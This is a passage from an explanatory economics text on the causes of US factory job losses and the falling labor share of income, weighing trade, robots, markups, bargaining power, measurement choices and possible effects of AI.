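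Several other possible causes affected many of the same people. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld (2011) attributed a fifth to a third of the growth in wage inequality between 1973 and 2007 to the decline of unions. The federal minimum wage lost much of its value to inflation in the 1980s, when low earners were falling behind fastest. David Lee (1999) attributed most of the growing gap at the bottom of the wage scale to this loss of value, although Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith (2016) later found a considerably smaller effect. Imports from China also reduced earnings in competing industries, especially for workers whose wages were already low.

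Acemoglu and Restrepo's result held up when they checked for unions, trade and market power, which explained little. This is real evidence for automation, but it isn't conclusive, because the causes affect one another. High union wages give a company a reason to buy robots, and robots then reduce the union's membership. As with the four clerks, two studies can attribute the same loss to different causes and both be right.

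Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew (2023) found that after 2020, while employers were struggling to find staff, pay at the bottom rose much faster than pay at the top, undoing a sizable part of the increase in inequality since 1980. The use of robots and software did not fall in those years, so the wage gap must also depend on how hard employers have to compete for workers.

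## US factory jobs after 2000: robots, Chinese imports and mismeasured productivity

American factories employed about 17 million people through most of the 1990s. Between 2000 and 2007 they cut 3.4 million jobs, a fifth of the total, and they cut more during the Great Recession. In 2016 they still employed almost five million fewer people than in 2000. China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, and its exports to the United States surged while American carmakers were installing robots. Either imports or robots could explain why a factory needed fewer workers, and economists can't separate the two effects using national job totals.

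### The Ball State calculation

The best-known attempt to divide up the losses came from two economists at Ball State University in Indiana. Hicks and Devaraj (2015), in *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America*, calculated how many workers factories would have needed in 2010 if each worker had produced only as much as in 2000:

$$\text{workers needed} = \frac{\text{output in 2010}}{\text{output per worker in 2000}}$$

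Hicks and Devaraj estimated that factories would have needed about 20.3 million workers if productivity had not grown. Factories employed 12.1 million, so productivity growth seemed to have made 8.2 million workers unnecessary. Hicks and Devaraj also divided the 5.6 million jobs that factories lost among three causes. Productivity accounted for 87.8% of the loss and trade for 13.4%, while growing demand from American customers offset 1.2%. They attributed higher productivity mainly to automation and information technology, so many readers concluded that machines had taken nearly nine in ten of the lost jobs.

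Hicks and Devaraj warned that the 8.2 million figure was only an illustration, though they gave no such warning about the 88%. Without higher productivity, goods would have cost more and customers would have bought fewer, so factories would never have needed 20 million people.

Their explanation does not fit the timing well. Campbell (2017), in *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, a blog post named after the report, points out that productivity growth did not speed up after 2000 and may have slowed. By the same arithmetic, factory employment would have risen by 60% between 1987 and 2000 if productivity had not grown, but it hardly changed, because output grew about as fast as productivity. An explanation of the sudden losses after 2000 therefore has to include why output stopped growing as fast as productivity.

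### Better computers and closed sewing rooms

In *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, Houseman (2018) traced much of the measured productivity growth to one industry, computers and electronics. If buyers will pay 15% more for a faster model, government statisticians count 100 of the new computers as 115 of the old ones. A factory that makes as many computers as last year with the same staff then appears 15% more productive in the statistics, even though it hasn't automated any work.

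Houseman agrees with the adjustment, since a faster computer is worth more to its owner. But it greatly affects the manufacturing totals, even though the industry makes up only about 13% of manufacturing by value. Between 1977 and 2016, the industry's measured output grew by 19,257%, while output in the rest of manufacturing grew by 45%.

The Ball State figures are distorted in the same way. According to Hicks and Devaraj, computer and electronics makers would have needed 5.0 million workers in 2010 at 2000 productivity, but they employed 1.1 million. That gap of 3.9 million is almost half the 8.2 million gap for all manufacturing, and more than five times the number of jobs that computer and electronics makers lost.

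Houseman used this kind of accounting to examine why factory employment grew more slowly than other private employment between 1977 and 2016. Productivity accounted for 85% of the gap in growth with the computer industry included and 39% without it.

Even the 39% doesn't measure automation, because productivity can rise without any new machines. Suppose a furniture company employs 100 people who sew cushions, each adding $50,000 of value a year, and 100 who build frames, each adding $150,000. The average is $100,000 per worker. Then cheap cushions from China force the company to close its sewing room. The remaining 100 workers produce $15 million, or $150,000 each, so productivity has risen by half. At the old productivity, $15 million of output would have taken 150 workers. The Ball State formula attributes 50 of the 100 lost jobs to productivity, even though imports caused all 100.

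Real furniture makers did something similar. Houseman describes research by Thomas Holmes on two very large plants that had survived the surge in Asian imports of wooden furniture. One sold furniture that customers assembled themselves, and the other imported all its wooden furniture from China.

Changes in output are a better clue. A machine that cuts costs should normally let an industry lower its prices and sell more, whereas imports take away its customers. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2014 that when productivity rose quickly in American industries that used a lot of information technology, output fell and employment fell even faster. Houseman takes this as a sign of import competition. It isn't proof, because demand can fall for other reasons, such as readers giving up printed newspapers.

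Houseman concludes that trade and globalization were the main cause of the collapse in factory jobs after 2000. Fort, Pierce and Schott are more cautious in *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2018). They find support for both trade and technology in data on individual firms and plants, but stress that the total contribution of either is hard to estimate. Houseman's corrections remove an argument that automation caused the losses, but they don't by themselves show how many jobs were lost because of imports.

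### Comparing towns by what they make

To estimate that number, economists turned from national accounts to comparisons of places. They divide the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. No official source counts the robots or the Chinese competitors that each zone faces, so researchers estimate its exposure from the industries it had before the change began:

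$$\text{exposure}_c = \sum_i \ell_{ci} \, g_i$$

Here *ℓ* is the share of workers in zone *c* who were in industry *i* at the start, and *g* is the change that affected that industry everywhere, such as the number of new robots per thousand workers. Economists call this a shift-share or Bartik measure.

In an example with two invented towns, carmakers install 20 robots per thousand workers and furniture makers install none. Imports from China rise by $20,000 per worker in furniture but not in cars.

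| | Car town | Furniture town |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in cars | 20% | 5% |
| Share of workers in furniture | 5% | 20% |
| Exposure to robots (per thousand workers) | 4 | 1 |
| Exposure to imports (per worker) | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Fall in the employment rate (points) | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Let *r* be the effect of one robot per thousand workers and *m* the effect of $1,000 of imports per worker. If nothing else happened in either town, then

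$$4r + m = 2.2 \qquad r + 4m = 2.8$$

and the only solution is *r* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.6. Robots cost the car town 1.6 points and the furniture town 0.4.

The calculation works because the towns specialize in different industries. If both had the same mix, the two equations would have the same left-hand side and nobody could separate the effect of robots from the effect of imports. The calculation also has to use each town's earlier mix of industries, because a town whose furniture factories have already closed would look safe from imports if researchers used today's mix.

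With hundreds of zones, researchers can also estimate the change common to all of them and adjust for differences such as education and age. As with AI exposure, the result is still a comparison, not a national total.

### The China shock

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) made this comparison famous with *The China Syndrome*, which covers 1990 to 2007. They worried mainly that US imports might rise because Americans were spending more, or because an American industry was failing for reasons unrelated to China. They therefore used China's sales to eight other rich countries to predict US imports from China in each industry. If sales of Chinese toys were also rising in Germany and Japan, the cause was probably in China.

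An extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people with a factory job by about 0.6 percentage points. Autor and colleagues estimated that Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment over the period, counting only the import growth they could attribute to changes in China.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson later extended the estimate to 1999–2011 with Acemoglu and Brendan Price. They estimated that direct competition from China eliminated about 560,000 factory jobs, roughly a tenth of the factory jobs lost in those years. The total rose to between 2.0 and 2.4 million when they included job losses at the affected factories' suppliers and at shops and services where laid-off workers had spent their wages. Many of these jobs were outside manufacturing.

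Hicks and Devaraj thought their results agreed with this research. They attributed about 750,000 lost factory jobs to trade, or 1.6 million lost jobs across the economy when they included effects on other sectors. The dispute was therefore more about the losses they attributed to productivity than about the direct damage from imports.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that places more exposed to Chinese imports still had lower factory employment and lower total employment in 2019, although China's share of the market had stopped growing fast around 2010. They estimated that imports explained 55% of the fall since 2000 in the share of people with factory jobs, and that most of the lost factory jobs were not offset by gains in other employment.

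Estimates of China's share of the factory job losses run from a tenth to more than half, depending on the years and the indirect effects they include. All of them face the problem that jobs lost in one place may have been gained in another. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that Chinese competition moved jobs from factories in the American interior to services on the coasts. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro used a model of the whole economy to estimate that Chinese competition eliminated about 550,000 factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, with other industries taking on many of the workers.

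### Robots and local employment

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) applied the same method to industrial robots. These machines need no human operator, and a company can reprogram them for different manual tasks, such as welding or packing. Between 1993 and 2007, American companies added about one robot for every thousand workers.

For each of 19 industries, they first calculated how many robots had arrived beyond what the industry's growth would have required:

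$$g_i = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{L_0} - (\text{output growth}) \times \frac{M_0}{L_0}$$

*M* is the number of robots at the start and the end, and *L* is the initial number of workers in thousands. If an industry with 1,000 workers goes from 10 robots to 25 while its output grows by 50%, the result is 15 − 5 = 10. Acemoglu and Restrepo then multiplied these figures by each zone's industry shares in 1970, long before most of the robots arrived.

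They used robot data from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in adopting robots. American companies sometimes buy robots because of local problems that also eliminate jobs. A strong union in Detroit, for example, might push up wages and give carmakers a reason both to automate and to leave. Robot use in Swedish factories better reflects what the technology had become able to do.

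One more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. The fall in employment comes to about six jobs per robot. About a third of the jobs lost were in factories, and most of the rest were in businesses such as construction, shops and personal services, which lose customers when factory workers lose their pay.

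Several results suggest that the job losses attributed to robots were not actually caused by Chinese imports. Within manufacturing, robots and Chinese imports were mostly concentrated in different industries (correlation −0.39). When Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for imports and routine jobs, their estimate of the effect of robots hardly changed. Industries that installed more robots also produced more while employing fewer people, as one would expect from automation. In the same data, imports from China lowered local employment by about one percentage point, 2.5 times as much as robots did.

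They also checked whether the exposed zones were already declining. Between 1970 and 1990, zones that would later be exposed to robots did about as well as others, most clearly when larger zones were given more weight. When all zones were weighted equally, the estimate for the earlier period was −0.22 points, more than 40% of the later effect measured the same way. The margin of error includes zero, but it doesn't rule out an earlier trend of some size.

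### From local losses to a national figure

If each zone lost as many jobs as the local estimate implies, the robots installed by 2007 would have eliminated 756,000 jobs. But this sum leaves out benefits that spread beyond the zones with robots. A robot in Michigan makes cars cheaper for someone in Arizona, who can spend the savings on something else, and the profits it generates may go to a shareholder in Boston.

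Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to account for these benefits. Based on engineering and business studies, they assumed that a robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over and cuts the cost of those tasks by 30%. They then chose values for how readily people stop working when wages fall and how easily a zone can get more robots, so that the model reproduced their local results for employment and wages. In the model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, which is about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot.

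In *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (Economic Policy Institute, 2017), Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens accepted the local estimates in the 2017 version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs*, but not its national estimate of 0.18 to 0.34 points. Their main objection was that the paper's model assumes full employment in both 1990 and 2007 and lets supply and demand alone determine wages. In such a model, weak consumer spending can't cause unemployment, and higher government spending can't create jobs. The model also has no unions, so it can't account for robots lowering wages by weakening unions.

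This makes the national figure uncertain, but not necessarily too high. Mishel and Bivens acknowledge that dropping these assumptions could make the estimated losses larger. If robots move income from workers to wealthy owners, who save more of it, total spending may fall, causing further job losses.

The choice of model makes little difference in explaining the factory losses after 2000. A third of 756,000 is about 250,000 factory jobs over 17 years, with no allowance for gains elsewhere, whereas factories lost 3.4 million jobs in the seven years after 2000. Industrial robots can therefore explain only a small part of those losses, though the calculation doesn't include other machines, such as computer-controlled lathes.

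### The weight of the car industry

The share of workers in the car industry explains 67% of the differences between zones in exposure to robots. So the robot study largely compares places that make cars with places that don't.

Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Isaac Sorkin and Henry Swift (2020) showed that a shift-share comparison is equivalent to using each industry's local share as a separate source of evidence and then taking a weighted average of the results. By this method, the car industry gets between 50% and 90% of the weight in Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimates. Their study therefore relies on the assumption that, without robots, places with many car workers would have developed like other places. But car towns had other troubles in those years, including foreign competition and suppliers moving to Mexico.

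Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this by estimating the effects of car-industry robots and other robots separately. In their main comparison, the effect per robot was 0.46 points in the car industry and 0.37 in other industries, a difference that could easily be chance. Leaving out the ten most exposed zones, mostly in Michigan and Ohio, made the overall effect larger. The results also held when they allowed for imports from Mexico and for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea. This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to the car industry or the region around Detroit, though the estimate for other industries is less precise.

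Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel (2022) described another way for such a study to be valid. It can be valid however much towns differ, provided that the changes hit industries more or less at random and that there are many industries. Suppose a coin toss decided which of 400 industries got robots. About half of the industries in trouble for other reasons would get robots and half would not, so the effects of those troubles would cancel out. They may not cancel out with 19 industries, one of which dominates.

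The China study is stronger because it uses hundreds of narrow industries, but Borusyak and colleagues found a weakness in it too. A place with more factories automatically has more exposure to imports, and manufacturing was shrinking for several reasons at once. When they allowed manufacturing-heavy places to follow their own path in each decade, the estimated effect of Chinese imports fell by about half but remained clearly negative.

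### Germany and the pooled studies

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States, yet its factory employment fell by less than 9% between 1998 and 2014, according to figures that Houseman cites. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner (2021) used a method much like Acemoglu and Restrepo's to compare local labor markets in Germany from 1994 to 2014. Each robot was associated with about two fewer factory jobs, but service employers in the same area added about as many, so total employment did not fall.

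German manufacturers mostly kept their existing workers, often in new tasks, and hired fewer young people. The German results are consistent with the American finding that robots take over factory work, but they show that the effect on total employment can depend on the country, perhaps because German employers find it harder to dismiss people or because German industry was exporting more.

Dario Guarascio, Alessandro Piccirillo and Jelena Reljic have since pooled 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies. They found signs that researchers or journals had favored negative results, and after they corrected for this, the average effect was close to zero. Anne Jurkat, Rainer Klump and Florian Schneider pooled estimates of the effect on wages and also found an average near zero.

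These averages count against the idea that robots have generally caused large job losses. But they combine estimates for firms that bought robots with estimates for whole towns. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found that French manufacturers grew after buying robots, while their competitors shrank by enough to lower employment in the industry as a whole. Averaging the growth of such buyers with job losses in towns can give zero even if jobs have disappeared.

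### Aging as a cause of automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) found in *Demographics and Automation* that aging is one of the causes of automation, although most disputes about employment treat the two as rival explanations. Countries whose workforces aged faster installed more robots, and aging accounted for about a third of the differences between countries in robot adoption. Factories depend on middle-aged people for much of their manual work, so employers have more reason to buy machines when these workers become scarce.

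This supports the use of European data in the American robot study. If Italian factories bought robots because Italy's population was aging, their purchases were largely unrelated to other problems in Michigan's economy.

Subtracting the effect of aging can also remove job losses caused by robots, because factories install more robots when aging makes workers scarce. Suppose that when the share of older people in a region rises by one percentage point, retirement lowers the employment rate by 1 point. Local factories respond to the shortage by installing 0.5 more robots per thousand workers, and each additional robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.4 points. The employment rate then falls by 1.2 points in all. A researcher who first measures how employment falls with aging will get 1.2 points. Subtracting that amount before looking for the effect of robots also removes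 the 0.2 points that robots caused.

The researcher can avoid this by estimating the effects of robots and aging together, then multiplying the effect per robot by all the new robots, including those that factories bought because of aging. That works only if some regions bought robots for other reasons, because the data can't separate robots from aging if the two always rise together. Abraham and Kearney's simpler correction to the national employment rate, which holds the population's age mix fixed, doesn't have this problem. It removes the effect of having more 70-year-olds but still counts the job lost when a robot replaces a 45-year-old welder.

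## The fall in labor's share of income: automation, market power or measurement

The labor share is the portion of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of companies and machines. It can fall even when workers keep their jobs. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that the US labor share stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until 2001 and then began to fall (reported in EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Economists have proposed at least six causes, and some think much of the decline comes from accounting.

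### Three accounting choices

BLS calculates labor's share by dividing workers' compensation by the value of output, according to *Estimating the US labor share*, an article on its method. Both the numerator and the denominator involve choices. In an economy that produces $100 of output, employees might get $54 in pay and benefits, self-employed people $10, and the owners of companies and buildings $36, of which they need $14 to replace worn-out equipment.

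The first choice concerns the self-employed. A plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and the tools, and no record separates the two. The economist Jared Bernstein, once a self-employed musician, raises the same problem in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* Statisticians have several ways to handle it:

| Treatment of self-employed income | Labor income | Labor share |
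|---|---|---|
| Count none of it as pay | $54 | 54% |
| Split it as in the rest of the economy | $60 | 60% |
| Credit the self-employed with employees' average hourly pay (here $8 in total) | $62 | 62% |
| Count all of it as pay | $64 | 64% |

BLS's headline series covers nonfarm businesses and leaves out households and government (Mullin 2019, *Three Measures of Labor's Share*). It credits the self-employed with average hourly pay and counts the rest of their income as capital income. This matters for the trend mainly when self-employed incomes and wages grow at different rates. Suppose surgeons and fund managers with their own firms do very well, and self-employed income rises from $10 to $14, raising total income from $100 to $104. The BLS method still credits the self-employed with $8 of pay, so the extra $4 goes to capital and the labor share drops from 62% to 59.6%. *The Decline of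 the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin 2013) attributed about a third of the published decline over the previous quarter century to this treatment of the self-employed.

The second choice is whether to subtract depreciation. Nobody can spend the $14 that replaces worn-out equipment. Without that $14, the share in the second row of the table is 60 out of 86, or 70%. Software becomes obsolete within a few years while a factory building lasts for decades, so depreciation takes a growing part of output as companies computerize. Benjamin Bridgman of the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the US share fell less after he subtracted depreciation and production taxes, and that this adjusted share was within its historical range when the usual measure was at a record low.

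The third choice is how to count companies' spending on software and research. US statisticians used to treat it as a running cost, like electricity. They reclassified software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013, and recalculated earlier years to match. Investment is part of output, so the change raised measured output, and statisticians count all the extra income as capital's. If companies in the example spend $2 on software and research, the labor share is 60 out of 102, or 58.8%. If that spending grows to $8, the share falls to 60 out of 108, or 55.6%, even though workers' pay hasn't changed.

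Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020) undid the reclassification and found that the US labor share then had no downward trend since 1947. They attribute the entire decline to the reclassification. The decline could still be real, because a company that owns a useful program can earn money from it for years, and the old accounts left out this income. But some of this income is probably pay for work, such as that of founders who accept low salaries in return for shares. How much of the decline is real depends on who receives the income, which the national accounts don't record.

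According to EconoTimes, Barr also put some of the decline down to accounting, but still saw the share trending downward after correcting for it.

### The latest figures and the business cycle

The latest official figure for the labor share is 52.8%, for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9% for early 2000 and 53.7% for the first quarter of 2026. The 11-point drop from 2000 to 2026 is approximate because BLS revises old figures, but most of it happened years before ChatGPT.

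A Commerce Department measure is lower still. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 could be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This measure counts no self-employed income as pay, and its total includes the rental value of owner-occupied homes, which generates almost no wages. These differences in definition therefore explain most of the gap between 52.8% and 49.6%.

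The labor share's growth rate is approximately the growth rate of real hourly pay minus that of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, real pay fell at an annual rate of 3.3% and productivity rose at an annual rate of 1.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Together these imply that the labor share fell by about 0.6 percentage points over the quarter. The published share fell by 0.9 points, and the gap between the two figures could come from revisions or from business prices rising faster than consumer prices. More than two-thirds of the 0.6 points came from pay lagging behind inflation, which could have happened without any new technology.

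Over four quarters, by contrast, real pay fell by only 0.1%, so almost all of the year's decline in the share came from productivity gains that weren't matched by higher real pay. Productivity then rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter and labor costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 2.0%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The labor share is unit labor cost divided by the price of output, so the share would have dropped to about 52.5% even if prices hadn't changed. The first official estimate, reported a month earlier in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), showed unit labor costs falling at a rate of only 0.7%.

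A fall like this is normal when productivity jumps. Companies hold on to staff when a recession starts, so output drops faster than payrolls and the labor share rises. In the recovery, output and profits rebound before pay does, and the share falls. Ríos-Rull and Santaeulàlia-Llopis (2010) found that the US share drops at first after an unexpected rise in productivity, then climbs above its starting point over the following years. The decline of 2025 and 2026 could reverse in the same way if pay catches up. The decline since 2000 has lasted through several business cycles, so it needs another explanation.

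### Cheaper machines and work sent abroad

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) found that labor's share of corporate income had fallen by about five percentage points worldwide since 1975, and that it had fallen in most of the countries with good data. Explanations that rely on American unions or monopolies can't easily account for a decline in so many countries. Karabarbounis and Neiman pointed to the price of machinery and other investment goods, which had fallen by about a quarter relative to consumer goods as computers improved.

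Whether cheaper machines lower the labor share depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily companies replace workers with machines when machines get cheaper. If the price of machines falls by 10%, companies use about σ × 10% more of them per worker, so spending on machines relative to wages changes by roughly

$$(\sigma - 1) \times 10\%$$

Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated σ at about 1.25, which makes the change +2.5%, and concluded that cheaper investment goods explained about half of the global decline. Most other estimates are below 1. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021), for example, put σ for US manufacturing between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6 the change is −4%. With any σ below 1, cheaper machines would raise the labor share, so they could not explain its fall.

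Elsby and his coauthors favored offshoring as the explanation. Suppose a clothing company sells $100 of shirts, pays $60 to people who sew and $10 to designers, and keeps $30. Its labor share is 70%. If it has the shirts sewn abroad for $50, it adds only $50 of value, and the $10 it pays designers makes its labor share 20%. Elsby and his coauthors found that the payroll share had fallen more in industries where competition from imports had grown more. If imports caused those falls, they could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points by which the payroll share had fallen over the previous quarter century.

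This evidence is weaker than the China study's evidence on jobs, because Elsby and colleagues could not isolate the imports that rose for reasons unrelated to the American industry. The labor share also fell in China, where much of the sewing moved.

### Dominant firms and higher markups

The national labor share can fall even if the labor share stays the same in every company. If a chain of shops pays 70% of its income to workers and an online retailer with the same income pays 40%, their combined labor share is 55%. If the online retailer grows to account for 70% of their total income, the combined share falls to 49%.

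David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen (2020) found in US census data from 1982 to 2012 that labor's share fell mostly because sales moved to large firms that spend little of their income on labor. The share hardly changed in the average firm, and it fell more in industries where the biggest firms gained more of the market. Cheaper computers or weaker unions should have lowered the share in ordinary firms too, so they are less likely to be the main cause. These findings don't explain why the large firms need so little labor. Joachim Hubmer and Pascual Restrepo argue that big firms automate first because they can spread the fixed cost over more sales. If so, automation partly explains the rise of dominant firms.

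Others think dominant firms charge too much. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020) estimated the markup, the ratio of a company's price to the cost of making one more unit, from company accounts:

$$\text{markup} = \theta \times \frac{\text{sales}}{\text{variable costs}}$$

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when a company uses 1% more of its variable inputs, such as materials and production labor. If θ is 0.85, a company whose variable costs are 70% of sales has a markup of 1.21, which rises to 1.60 if those costs fall to 53% of sales. De Loecker and his coauthors found a similar rise for listed American companies, from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. Most of the rise occurred among the firms with the highest markups, and the typical firm's markup barely changed.

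The estimated rise in markups depends on which costs count as variable. De Loecker and his coauthors left out much of the cost of marketing and administration, and James Traina (2018) found that most of the rise disappeared when he included it. Automation can also distort the estimate. If a company replaces production workers with software that its accountants record as overhead, variable costs fall and the estimated markup rises even if competition is as strong as before.

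Simcha Barkai (2020) reached a similar conclusion without using markups. Barkai calculated the cost of capital by multiplying the value of companies' buildings and equipment by the return investors would need, based on interest rates and depreciation. In US corporations outside finance, labor's share and capital's share of income both fell between 1984 and 2014, while the share left as pure profit rose by more than 13 percentage points. If income had shifted from workers to machines, capital's share should have risen.

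This is the best evidence that market power, rather than automation, reduced labor's share, but it relies heavily on falling interest rates. For a company with capital worth $200 and output of $100, a drop in the required return from 12% to 8% cuts the cost of capital from $24 to $16, and the other $8 becomes pure profit. If investors in risky companies still wanted 12%, there would be no extra profit. Part of the profit may also be a return on assets missing from the accounts, such as brands or the way a company organizes its work.

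### Bargaining power

Companies can raise their profits by paying less as well as by charging more. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020) estimated how much extra pay workers get over similar workers elsewhere for being in a union, a large company or a well-paying industry. In US corporations outside finance, they found that this extra pay fell from about 12% of net output in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s, enough to explain the whole fall in the labor share there. They also argued that workers' weaker bargaining power explains why unemployment could fall so low in the 2010s without pushing up inflation, and that higher markups don't explain this.

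If lost bargaining power were the main cause, labor's share of income should have fallen most in the industries where unions weakened most. Elsby and colleagues found only weak support for this. But comparing industries can miss a broader effect, since companies without unions may once have paid well to keep unions out.

### Why automation looks like a higher markup

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) estimated that machines taking over people's work reduced demand for labor across the economy by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new kinds of work for people offset nearly all of this loss. After 1987, this displacement reduced demand by about 0.7% a year, while new kinds of work added about 0.35%.

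They inferred displacement from falls in industries' labor shares that changes in wages and capital prices couldn't explain. A rise in markups would therefore count as displacement too. To see why, suppose that people do a fraction λ of all tasks, measured by cost, and machines do the rest. Wages are then λ times total cost. If a company sells at a markup μ over cost, with unit costs the same at any scale, its income is μ times total cost, so

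$$\text{labor share} = \frac{\lambda}{\mu}$$

With λ at 0.72 and μ at 1.2, labor's share is 60%. If the company raises its markup to 1.35, the share falls to 53.3%. If it keeps the markup at 1.2 and automates a ninth of the human tasks, λ drops to 0.64 and the share is again 53.3%. Payroll and income figures don't distinguish the two causes, but output and investment should differ. Automation makes production cheaper, so output should grow and companies should invest more. A higher markup raises prices, so customers buy less and companies need less equipment.

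### Separating causes by their signs

Drago Bergholt, Francesco Furlanetto and Nicolò Maffei-Faccioli (2022) turned this idea into a statistical method. Basic theory makes the following predictions about the causes they considered:

| Cause | Output | Investment | Wages | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher markups | Down | Down | Down | Up |
| Weaker worker bargaining power | Up | Up | Down | Up |
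| Cheaper capital goods | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Automation | Up | Up | Either way | Up |

Bergholt and his coauthors began with a model that forecasts each economic series from the past values of all of them. Its forecast errors are surprises, such as a quarter in which wages were lower and output higher than expected. Each surprise mixes several underlying causes, and the mixture can't be identified from the data alone. So they tried many mixtures by computer and kept only those in which each cause moved the series in the directions that their theoretical model predicted for the medium run. They then added up how much each cause had contributed to the fall in the labor share.

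Automation was found to be the main cause of the long-run decline in labor's share of income. Higher markups accounted for a significant part of the faster decline after 2000. Cheaper capital goods did not lower the share, because capital and labor were found to be complements, as in the studies that estimate an elasticity of substitution between them (σ) below 1.

The method is most reliable at telling higher markups from the other causes, because only higher markups reduce output while raising profits. It is less reliable at separating automation from weaker bargaining power, because automation can push wages either way. It takes tasks from people but makes the economy richer. If researchers assume that automation lowers wages, they will attribute the effects of any automation that raised wages to another cause. If they assume that it raises wages, they will make the same mistake with automation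 that lowered them.

Causes that aren't in the table are a bigger problem, because the method still has to assign their effects to something. When a company moves its sewing abroad, its profits and perhaps its output rise while its workers' pay falls, much as if it had bought sewing robots. Growing investment in software and research also raises measured output, investment and profits without raising wages. So the share attributed to automation may include some of the offshoring that Elsby and colleagues emphasized and some of the accounting effect that Koh and his coauthors found. Signs also restrict only the direction of each effect, so many mixtures with quite different sizes pass the test, and the middle one depends partly on how the computer draws them.

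### Explanations that add up to too much

Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield (2022) reviewed this research in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* and warned that the published explanations add up to far more than the decline. The estimates above already exceed it. Cheaper capital goods are estimated to explain half of the decline and offshoring about 85%, while lost bargaining power and the accounting of software and research are each estimated to explain all of it. These figures cover different countries, sectors and years, so adding them isn't strictly valid, but they can't all be right if the causes are separate.

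Many of the studies also attribute the decline to factors that themselves need explaining, such as markups and the size of the biggest firms, which result from other changes like better software or looser antitrust enforcement. A retailer might build an automated warehouse, undercut its rivals, grow dominant, and then raise its prices and resist a union's demands. Separate studies of automation, dominant firms, markups and bargaining power could each attribute the same lost income to a different cause. It would be better to ask what would have happened without the warehouse, but answering that requires cases where warehouses were built for reasons unrelated to competition and unions, and national data rarely include such cases.

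### Whether AI has lowered the share

Scheid (2026) attributes the record low in labor's share at least partly to AI adoption. The timing fits, but inflation and an ordinary productivity surge could also explain the 2026 figures. Barr was more cautious. He saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), and worried more that a handful of winning AI companies could collect most of the gains.

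In one of the few direct studies, Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini (2025) compared European regions since 2000 and found that a doubling of AI patenting was associated with a fall of 0.5% to 1.6% in a region's labor share, which is less than one percentage point for a region with a share of 52%. Patents show where companies invent AI, which may not be where it displaces workers, and the patents in the study mostly cover systems older than today's language models. Regions that file many AI patents may also have large technology firms whose labor shares are low for other reasons.

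AI can lower labor's share of national income without displacing any workers. Suppose workers get 54% of income in a $20 trillion economy, and a new chip designer produces $300 billion of value, mostly profit, and pays 15% of it to its staff. Labor's share would fall to 53.4%, even though everyone else kept the same job at the same pay. Spending on AI research also counts as investment, so a boom in it lowers the measured share in the way Koh and his coauthors described.

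Displacement by AI might be hard to see in labor's share of income. If AI had taken over 1% of the tasks that people were paid to do, and markups had stayed the same, the formula λ/μ would give a share of 53.5% instead of 54%. That half-point drop is smaller than the one BLS reported for the second quarter of 2026 alone.

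## Young workers in US payroll records since 2022

A loss of work too small to show up in national income can still be large for one group of workers. Since 2022, the debate about AI and jobs has mostly concerned Americans in their early twenties and a single study of them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to compare young people in jobs that AI can do with young people in other jobs. The researchers named it after the birds that once warned miners of gas because they think young workers may feel AI's effects first. The first version appeared in August 2025 and the latest in August 2026.

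### The payroll sample

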